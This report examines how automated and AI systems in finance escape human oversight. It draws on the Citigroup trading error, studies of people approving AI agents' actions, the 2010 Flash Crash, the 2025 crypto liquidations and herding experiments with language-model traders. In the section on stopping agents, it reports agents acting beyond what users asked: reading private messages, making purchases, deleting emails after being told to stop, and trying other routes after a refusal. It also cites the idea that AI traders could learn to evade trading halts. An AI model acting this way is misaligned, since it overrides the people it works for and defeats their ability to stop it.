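At Citigroup, the human in the loop approved the error. The British regulators that investigated were the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares.

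The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on a data feed that was down. With no price available, the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all those that could be overridden. Fixed limits cancelled $248 billion of the order. |
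| Moments later | A second pop-up gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". |
| 08:56:40 | The system rejected another $7 billion, and a trading algorithm began to sell the rest. Within six seconds it had generated 284 alerts about large orders. |
| 09:07 | The trader saw an unexpected position on a risk screen and found the mistake. |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order. |
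| 09:31 | A monitoring team emailed a colleague's desk about the incident. |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the order was cancelled. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. At that rate, the three and a half minutes between noticing the problem and cancelling the order cost about $12 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000.

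Automatic controls stopped far more of the order than people did. They blocked $255 billion before the selling started and suspended another $163 billion during it, together 94% of the order. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake.

The main fixed limit was $2 billion and applied to each stock separately. Hundreds of orders each passed it, although their total was far too large. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had limited the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

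### Too many alerts

A trader shown 711 warnings before a routine sale will probably not read them. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticised Citigroup because traders could easily "click through" the pop-up. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk dismissed a pop-up that turned out to matter. Problems with market data and price limits often triggered that warning, so by then it gave traders little information.

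Some of the people monitoring the trades got too many alerts, and others got too few. The desk responsible for the algorithm was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed its work to another desk six minutes before the error. The covering desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so that team missed most of the value at stake.

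Users of AI agents also approve requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them, though the sample is small and the habits are self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports leave out cases where users refused a harmful action, so they can't show how often asking for approval prevents damage.

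Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreaching ones, and spent about eight seconds on each decision on average.

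Some of those approvals were reasonable. The action people allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without it the figure falls to 32%. No real money was at stake, and a trader has more reason to be careful. But the experiment also undermines the obvious remedy of asking less often. When a model handled eight harmless actions and left only ten for people to judge, they allowed 46% of the unrequested ones. A third group could write rules in advance but mostly told the software to ask them each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

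### Trust in a system that usually works

Citigroup's trader looked for a particular number, found it and carried on. People checking an AI agent's work make a similar mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

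Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed, so a supervisor can't find the weak reviews by asking people how sure they are. Better programmers caught more faults, but people with more experience of AI agents didn't.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. When a hidden fault came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, people caught it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught it once in 11 times. The second group had only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is worrying for finance, where a system may work correctly for months between failures.

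*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites older experiments that found similar trust in other kinds of automation. In one, flight crews followed automated recommendations and cross-checked less. In another, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision also gets worse with time. They build on the "irony of automation", a 1983 idea that as a machine takes over more of a job, the person supervising it loses the practice needed to step in. A trader who no longer places large orders by hand may be slower to recognise an impossible one. Their position paper draws on research from many fields but doesn't measure how quickly people supervising AI agents lose this practice.

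### Who is allowed to stop it?

Seeing an error doesn't help much if the person who sees it can't stop it. In May 2021, a year before the $444 billion mistake, a software bug at Citigroup disabled the control against duplicate orders, and one client's order began generating about 600 new orders a second. An exchange noticed at 14:27, according to the PRA. Citigroup's technology team asked a trading desk for approval, then cancelled the original order by hand, finishing at 14:45. By then the system had generated more than a million orders, about 650,000 of them after the exchange noticed, assuming a steady 600 a second.

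The notice doesn't divide those 18 minutes between finding the problem, getting approval and cancelling the order. Knight's staff had no procedure to follow. The SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Refusing one of an AI agent's actions doesn't necessarily stop the agent. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, turned down several requests, and the agent tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended restriction. Yan also describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm first, and carried on after being told to stop. A bank therefore needs a way to cut off an agent's access that works even if the agent ignores instructions.

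There is only weak evidence on how many financial firms have a way for people to stop an automated error in time. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for AI agents. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the figure may not represent the industry. Among 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, 24 reported a formal policy, but whether a firm has such a policy may not indicate whether it has a good off switch.

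An off switch also has limited value if people don't know when to use it. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let students trade in an experimental market with simple robots that followed fixed rules. Students could stop their robots at any time in some sessions but not in others. The researchers had expected robots to keep prices closer to the asset's true value, but price bubbles were as large and as frequent as when people traded by hand. Early rounds also had more sudden crashes and surges. Students who traded by hand alongside their robots earned more, which may be because staying involved helped them or because they were better traders.

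### Diagnosis can take longer than the damage

While Citigroup's algorithm was selling, the desk that should have been watching it phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. The desk learned of the bank's own order only after the trader had cancelled it.

Finding a fault is slow even when people know where to look. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Each task involved a single function, much less code than a broker's order router. A trading firm's engineers know their systems better, but 10.8 minutes would still have cost about $110 million at Knight's average rate of loss.

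Staff can avoid much of this cost by stopping the system before they know what is wrong. Suppose disconnecting Knight's router for ten minutes by mistake would have cost $1 million in lost business, while leaving a real fault running for that long would have cost $100 million. By the threshold formula used for payments, Knight should disconnect if the chance of a real fault is above 1/101, or about 1%. Given the large positions that nobody could explain, the chance was surely higher than that.

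Stopping first can be the wrong choice when the system is doing something essential. If a program is selling futures to offset a client's purchases, disconnecting it leaves the bank exposed to price changes. The bank should therefore work out in advance what stopping each system would interrupt and how staff would carry on without it.

### Is it realistic to require approval?

Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that regulators can rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving each action of an agent on a long task as "impossible by construction". In fast trading, a firm would need 4,800 people working without a break to approve 600 orders a second if each decision took eight seconds, the pace in Yan's experiment.

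Others want to keep human approval for the actions that matter most. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action is hard to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need human supervision while they work, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which agents with a human in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones, but those studies tested computer tasks such as using websites, where the agent could wait for an answer.

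These positions are compatible, since Breeden objects only to requiring approval for every action. They leave open which actions count as consequential. A bank might require approval for any order above $5 million, but an agent could then place 100 orders of $1 million each without approval. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each stock had the same weakness. An approval rule should therefore apply to the total over a whole task or day.

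Approving an order should require more than a click. Citigroup's system displayed the total of one very consequential order and prompted the trader to confirm it, which the trader did. Requiring the trader to type the intended dollar value might have worked better, because the system could have compared the intended $58 million with the order's $196 billion and blocked it. A second person could also enter the amount independently. Either check takes a few seconds, which hardly matters for an order that will take all day to carry out.

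*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to ask people for approval less often. They can approve an agent's plan instead of each step, or let the agent act freely within fixed limits. Anthropic reported that the second method cut its coding agent's approval requests by 84%. That method is safe only if the limits are right, and a person who approves a plan still has to notice if the agent departs from it.

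### What can a person on the loop usefully do?

A person supervising automated trading can't judge hundreds of orders a second, but can compare their combined effect with what the firm intended. Citigroup's trader found the mistake this way, when the risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and falling instead of the expected plus $1.075 billion. The check worked because the expected figure came from the client's trade, not from the faulty order. A monitoring screen could make the same comparison continuously and put the largest difference at the top, instead of listing hundreds of separate warnings.

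The firm also has to keep the system slow enough for that person to matter. It can work this out from the relation between loss, rate and time:

highest acceptable rate of loss = largest acceptable loss / time a person needs to stop the system

If a firm can afford to lose $5 million and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the system must not be able to lose more than $1 million a minute. Knight's system lost about ten times that much per minute. Its unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second, so only an automatic control could have acted on it in time.

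Firms should base the five-minute figure on a drill rather than a guess. The person on duty would have to find the off switch, use it without asking another desk and confirm that orders had stopped. Firms should also run a drill on a bank holiday, when someone else may be covering. Drills probably won't keep people alert for long, because the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly in the programming experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them keep up their own skills. The better results of skilled programmers support the last recommendation.

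After a stop, speed matters less and people become more useful. They can find the cause, work out which customers' orders the system has already filled, and test a fix outside the live market. At Citigroup, staff could also release suspended orders, so a hurried decision could have sent orders to the market that the automatic controls had blocked.

Supervisors can do much less about trouble that starts outside their own firm. If prices are falling because many firms' systems are selling at once, each supervisor may see a program working normally and within its limits. Breeden therefore asks whether authorities can observe and contain the combined behaviour of trading agents across the financial system.

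## How do automated responses feed on one another until a market crashes?

A market can crash even when every automated system in it works as its owner intended. Many systems sell when prices fall, to limit their owners' losses. Each sale lowers the price a little more, which can make the next system sell. Systems following fixed rules drove such cascades in American shares in 2010 and in cryptocurrencies in 2025. The argument that AI would make them worse still rests mainly on theory.

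### How a 2% fall becomes a 10% fall

Suppose something lowers the price of a share by a fraction *d*. It could be bad news, a large seller or a fake headline, which a later section covers. The fall triggers automatic sales, and these push the price down by a further fraction *g* of the first fall, or *gd*. That second fall triggers more sales, which take off another *g*²*d*, and so on. While *g* is below 1, the falls add up to:

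total fall = *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*)

If *d* is 2% and *g* is 0.5, the price falls by 2%, then 1%, then 0.5%, and the total fall approaches 4%. If *g* is 0.8, the total approaches 10%. If *g* is 1 or more, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the price keeps falling until buyers step in or the automatic sellers have nothing left to sell.

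*g* depends on how much selling each percentage point of decline triggers and how far that selling moves the price. The same amount of selling moves the price further when it happens faster, if buyers arrive no faster than before. Suppose each 1% fall triggers $100 million of sales, new buyers bring $5 million a minute, and every $100 million of shares they don't buy lowers the price by 1%.

| Time over which the shares are sold | Taken by new buyers | Left over | *g* | Total fall after a 2% shock |
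|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $50 million | $50 million | 0.5 | 4% |
| 4 minutes | $20 million | $80 million | 0.8 | 10% |
| A few seconds | Almost nothing | Almost $100 million | Almost 1 | Continues until more buyers step in |

Sellers have the same number of shares to sell in each row. The price may recover once slower buyers arrive, but whoever sold at the bottom keeps the loss. If automation brought in buyers as quickly as sellers, *g* wouldn't have to rise.

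In a real crash, *g* also changes from minute to minute. It rises when market makers withdraw their offers to buy, and it falls as automatic sellers run out of assets to sell.

### The sale that began at 2:32 p.m.

In September 2010, staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, published their findings on the Flash Crash of May 6. Their report, one of three on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, so the two sets of findings aren't independent. The researchers had records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, by more than 15,000 accounts.

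Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and liquidity was shrinking. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when trading was heavier.

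High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever hold, and then began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut that holding by about 2,000 contracts, but they traded almost 140,000. Much of this trading was with one another, which the official report compared to a game of hot potato. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their net holding rose by only about 200.

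*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes the resulting loop, in which the fund's selling raised trading volume and the program responded by selling faster. If fast traders pass a contract around five times after the fund sells it, the program counts six contracts traded, although only one new contract has come onto the market. The formula above leaves out this loop because it covers only sales triggered by falling prices, not those triggered by rising volume.

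By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. In an earlier sale, the same fund group had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time. The group took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that sale, or fewer than 250 a minute.

Other traders carried the fall into the share market by buying the cheap futures while selling the shares in the index, or funds that hold them, to profit from the gap between the two prices. This trading is normally useful because it keeps the two markets in line and finds more buyers for whatever people are selling. On May 6 it spread the shortage of buyers from futures to shares.

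### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28, traders' standing orders to buy the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange, CME, then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its system does this when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, would move the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

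Trading resumed with an auction, and prices steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop. The fund's program kept selling after the pause. It took about 20 minutes in all, so it must have sold the other 40,000 contracts after trading resumed, mostly while prices were recovering. The market could absorb heavy selling again once buyers had returned.

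Individual shares fared worse because the pause applied only to the futures. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too sharply, and some firms stayed out of the market while they checked their data. That was sensible for each firm, but it removed many of the remaining buyers. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had started to recover, according to CME Group. The New York Stock Exchange had interrupted normal trading in the share, but orders went to other venues, where there may have been even fewer buyers.

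Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had placed stop-loss orders to protect themselves. A stop-loss order triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level, but the investor may get far less than that if nobody is buying. Nasdaq said it would cancel trades more than 60% off the market price, so some of these investors escaped the loss.

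### Was the fund to blame?

CME objected to the official account, arguing in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume traded while the fund was selling. The asset manager Waddell & Reed, widely reported to be the seller, said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

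It is more useful to compare the fund's sale with what intermediaries were willing to hold than with trading volume, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. While prices were falling, investors building up short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up long ones bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time. Without those sales, the gap might have been close to zero, although other investors would presumably have behaved differently.

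The May 6 sale differed from earlier large sales in its speed and in the state of the market at the time. Two one-day sales of E-minis in the previous 12 months were at least as large, one of them by the same fund group, and neither is remembered for a crash, so size alone can't explain what happened on May 6.

The evidence on high-frequency traders is mixed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their buying and selling followed price moves in much the same way during the fall as on the three days before, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour. This counts against the idea that the fast traders panicked, but they could still have worsened the crash, because they normally sell once they hold a few thousand contracts. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell sharply further. This fits Aldridge's conclusion from later research that they worsened the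 crash without starting it.

Other researchers put more weight on the state of the market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the futures and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, which would have cut off buyers who normally trade on price differences between the two. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash. The data company Nanex claims that the selling fund's program only waited for buyers to accept its price, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

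In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the market by placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel. The CFTC held him at least partly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A market with few buyers has a high *g*, so a trigger that would have been harmless on another day can cause a crash. The fund's program is still the most convincing trigger, because it was large compared with what intermediaries would hold and it sped up as conditions got worse.

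### Forced sales in October 2025

In 2010 a fund chose to sell. In cryptocurrency markets, exchanges' software sells customers' positions for them, whether they want it to or not.

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader who puts down $1,000 might hold a position worth $10,000. If the price falls by 10%, the deposit is gone, and the exchange or other traders bear any further loss. The exchange's software therefore closes the position before the deposit runs out, which is called liquidation. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes liquidation as crucial to keeping such exchanges solvent. But closing a bet that the price will rise means selling, which lowers the price for everyone still holding such a bet.

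On Friday, October 10, 2025, at 20:50 UTC, US President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. According to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, bitcoin was down about 10% on the day within half an hour, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 24 hours. Galaxy, an investment company, has a financial interest in Binance and Hyperliquid, two of the exchanges involved. The table combines Galaxy's timeline with figures from CoinGecko, a data company; *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026); and a Binance statement quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

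| Time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump posts the tariff threat, and crypto futures fall within minutes | Galaxy |
| 21:15 | Exchanges liquidate $3.21 billion in one minute | CoinGecko |
| 21:16–21:21 | Hyperliquid closes many traders' winning positions | *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their low | The Block |
| After 21:36 | USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, falls sharply on Binance | The Block |
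| 21:42–21:51 | USDe drops to about 65 cents on Binance | Galaxy |
| After 21:51 | Liquidations ebb and prices begin to recover | Galaxy |

About 1.6 million accounts lost positions, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. The $19 billion is the total size of those positions, so it overstates what traders lost; the trader with a $1,000 deposit, for example, counts as $10,000. CoinGecko puts liquidations in the first 40 minutes at $6.93 billion, a bit over a third of the total.

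The exchanges forced these sales using fixed rules, not AI, though some of the traders may have used machine learning. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that Hyperliquid publishes its liquidation rules and that they always give the same result in the same situation.

### One exchange's price for a dollar token

Traders can also use other tokens as their deposit, and the exchange's software has to value those tokens. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that many products valued them at the price on the exchange where the trader held the position. This seems reasonable, since the exchange would have to sell them there.

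USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed near a dollar on most other exchanges, and holders entitled to redeem it could still do so. Suppose a trader had 10,000 USDe on deposit and needed $8,000 to keep a position open. At 65 cents each, the tokens were worth only $6,500, so the software closed the position, even though they would have fetched almost $10,000 elsewhere. Two other tokens on Binance, which represent claims on the cryptocurrencies ether and solana, fell to between 80% and 90% below the value of those coins.

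The chief executive of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe by promoting USDe too aggressively. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao called the claim that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched". Both men have an obvious interest in the answer. The timing supports Zhao on the main point, because bitcoin reached its low about a quarter of an hour before USDe collapsed. According to Datawallet, Binance also said that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before its token prices went wrong. The wrong prices therefore can't have started the crash, but they did force out traders who had survived the first half hour.

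Binance paid affected users $283 million within days. It also changed its price index to account for a token's redemption value. Galaxy is sceptical of this kind of fix because, if the company behind a token fails, an index tied to redemption value will stay high after traders have lost confidence in the token.

### Why the exchange closed winning positions

Every futures contract has a winner and a loser. If the price falls so fast that the exchange can't sell the loser's position before the loser's deposit runs out, there isn't enough money to pay the winner in full. Hyperliquid and other exchanges then use auto-deleveraging, in which software cancels winning positions against losing ones. On October 10 Hyperliquid closed $2.05 billion of positions this way, including about $657 million in three waves within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*.

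This keeps the exchange solvent and prevents some forced selling, but it can unexpectedly expose the winners to losses. Suppose a fund owns $1 million of a small coin and has bet $1 million on the same coin falling, so that the two cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet because it is winning, the fund still owns the coin but has lost its protection. If the price is still falling, the fund's own rules may require it to sell.

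### How strong was the feedback?

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses Hyperliquid's public records to estimate *g* directly for that exchange. In the half hour after the tariff threat, each 1% fall set off about $59 million of forced sales, and each $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of about 0.2. At that level, a 2% shock grows to only 2.5%, so on this evidence a large initial shock caused most of the crash, and the chain reaction added a modest amount.

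This is partly because most forced sales never reached the open market. A backstop run by the exchange absorbed just under 63% of them. In the worst minute, 21:19, Hyperliquid's software forced $641 million of sales, and the backstop absorbed $576 million.

Between 21:20 and 22:10, a given amount of forced selling moved the price about six times as far as in the first half hour, because little liquidity was left. Yet *g* fell slightly, to 0.14, because so many of the positions that could be liquidated were already gone. Of the $733 million of forced sales that reached the order book, 88% came in the first 30 minutes.

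The true feedback was probably stronger. The estimate covers one exchange, but a forced sale on Binance also lowers the price on Hyperliquid and can trigger liquidations there. Garcia Seuma acknowledges this and leaves the combined effect for later work. A second estimate, of 0.12, compares all the forced sales after the threat with those in the first half hour. It probably misses most of the chain reaction, because it treats every sale in that half hour as part of the initial shock, and software can get through many rounds of selling in 30 minutes.

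The study also tested whether *g* could serve as a warning by checking whether price falls that began with a high *g* grew more than others. Across 157 cases they didn't, even though the test would have detected the expected effect more than 95% of the time. The formula helps explain how a cascade grows, but it shouldn't be expected to predict the size of the next crash.

### A model of an AI crisis

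*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI could shorten crises that once took days or weeks to minutes or hours, and make them more severe. In its model, investors decide whether to run, by selling risky assets or withdrawing money, or to stay and keep their positions. The model applies to bank runs as well as falling markets.

Let *θ* be the share of investors the system can lose before it breaks. An investor who stays pays *c*, and receives *b* if there is no crisis, where *b* is larger than *c*. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing. Investors don't know *θ* exactly, and their estimates differ slightly.

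Consider an investor whose estimate is right on the borderline between running and staying. This investor has no idea what the others will do, so every share of runners from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that the share is below *θ* is then simply *θ*. Staying pays *bθ* on average and costs *c*, so the investor is indifferent when:

*θ*\* = *c* / *b*

A system weaker than *θ*\* has a crisis, and a stronger one survives. If *c* is 6 and *b* is 10, any system that can't survive losing 60% of its investors has a crisis.

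AI enters through speed. In the model, a person who tries to run gets out in time with probability *p*, and an AI system always does. If a share *µ* of investors use AI, the threshold becomes:

*θ*\* = (*c* / *b*) × [(1 − *µ*)*p* + *µ*]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. Slow people make the system safer because those who fail to leave in time don't drain it. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.6 and half of the people who try to leave succeed. Without AI, the threshold is 0.30. It rises to 0.45 if half the investors use AI, and to 0.60 if all of them do. A system that can survive losing 40% of its investors is safe in the first market but breaks in the other two, even though its finances are the same.

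If AI only gives each investor a more accurate private estimate of *θ*, the threshold stays the same, but investors behave more uniformly on either side of it. Fewer run needlessly when *θ* is above the threshold, and almost all run when it is below.

Shared information is more dangerous because, if investors rely heavily on the same public signal, the model can have two outcomes for the same *θ*. Either everyone stays because they expect others to stay, or everyone runs because they expect others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely because firms buy the same data and use similar models.

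### When AI calms a market

In the same model, AI calms markets when a shock is small. Investors with poor information may sell because they can't tell a minor problem from a serious one. With better information they stay, and some may buy what others are selling in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce day-to-day price swings but make rare, extreme ones worse.

This could make AI look safer than it is, since firms would see years of good results before a crisis tested it. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI learns from past data, but each crisis has new features, so firms may trust it most when it is least reliable.

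They also think a central bank could prevent some runs by committing to lend automatically once prices fell by a set amount. An AI system that expected the fall to stop there would have less reason to run before the others.

### How much does the model prove?

According to the formula, a reliable exit makes runs more likely, whether or not it involves AI. A fixed rule that always sells in time has the same effect, and so does a banking app that lets people move their savings at midnight. If every person could already get out, *p* would be 1 and adding AI wouldn't change the threshold. In share trading, where programs already sell within a fraction of a second, *p* may be close to 1. AI would matter more where people still decide slowly, such as when a company's treasurer chooses whether to leave money in a troubled bank.

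The model also doesn't measure time. It represents speed only as the chance of getting out, so the claim that a crisis would take minutes comes from the accompanying verbal argument, not the mathematics. The Flash Crash supports that claim to some extent, but it also shows that markets could collapse in minutes without AI. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that high-frequency programs have narrow goals in one or a few related markets, while AI could act across many markets and learn to get around trading halts. That is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

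The model also leaves out bargain hunters, who make money by buying when others run. Its investors can only run or stay. In 2010 bargain hunters took most of the contracts that the intermediaries wouldn't hold. If AI helps them spot a price that is too low and buy within seconds, it reduces *g*. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that advanced AI might support liquidity better than today's programs do, but they worry that under stress it might learn to exploit weaker traders instead.

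Two of the mechanisms also counteract each other. A run driven only by expectations requires shared information to be accurate relative to what each investor knows privately. AI could improve either kind of information. Such runs become less likely if AI mostly gives firms better private estimates, but more likely if it mostly leads them to the same conclusions from the same data. The mathematics can't determine which effect is larger, but experiments on whether AI agents act alike, covered in the next section, provide some evidence.

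## Do AI trading agents react more alike than people do?

AI trading agents seem to vary less than people in how they respond to the same information, so many of them could sell at once without copying anyone. In laboratory markets, though, they copy other traders less than finance professionals do. The evidence comes from simulations, and the results change with the task, the prompt and the mix of models in the market.

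### Three causes of similar trades

Herding means that many traders act alike, either by copying one another or by reading the same signals the same way. Suppose a hundred funds sell a bank's shares within the same minute. They may be copying one another, or they may have used similar models to read the same report about the bank's losses and separately reached the same conclusion. Programs that trade against each other for a long time can also learn to coordinate without any agreement, because a certain pattern of trades is profitable for all of them.

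The remedy depends on why traders act alike. Hiding each trader's orders from the others would prevent copying, but it wouldn't stop a hundred models from responding to the report in the same way. Either cause can raise *g*, the strength of the feedback described in the last section, because funds that would have sold at different times during the afternoon all sell together.

### Do language models copy other traders?

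In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

Groups of eight traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100, with a starting price of 50. Each trader has a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing it, traders state what they would do for each colour. A computer then picks one of them to trade and adjusts the price. Traders who would buy on either colour are ignoring their signal. They are copying others if most earlier trades were purchases, and betting against the crowd if most were sales.

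In one version of the game, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so copying is never profitable. In the other, the price adjusts slowly because the software that sets it is based on the assumption that most trades carry no information. Copying can then be profitable, because the price doesn't yet fully reflect what earlier traders knew.

| Decision | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
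|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whatever its colour | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one colour and do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

When the models made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always bet against the crowd. The professionals sometimes copied it.

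This independence was partly a mistake. In one round, earlier sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent decided to buy despite a bad signal, reasoning that a 30% chance of being worth 100 made the asset worth 30. But the earlier sales implied that the chance was only about 16%, and the bad signal should have lowered it to about 7%, so the agent should have sold. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations that Hansen and Lee examined, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. When prices adjusted slowly, copying would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never copied.

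The models did copy when the prompt told them it was the best choice. In the slow version, following the crowd would have been profitable in 82% of decisions, and with this prompt the models did so in 47% of all decisions. Their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Telling them only to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits made little difference. Hansen and Lee expect real firms to tune their models for profit, which could bring copying back. But a firm can't write such a precise prompt, because nobody knows when copying is optimal outside a laboratory.

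The experiment also gives reason to worry about shared information. The models' trades differed mainly because their private signals differed. If all eight agents had received the same good signal in the slow version, nearly all would have bought, while the professionals' choices would have varied more. Hansen and Lee also cite a study by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes of price forecasts in laboratory markets, in which language models' answers varied less than people's.

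Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the change. If everyone in a market had used the older model, prices would have moved the wrong way even though no trader was copying another.

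All four models are now old, and their results varied widely around the average. With full price adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed both signals in only 37% of decisions, fewer than the professionals, while Llama 3 did so in 98%. The human results, published in 2009, come from only 32 people, and the models may have seen the experiment in their training data.

### Do better models act more alike?

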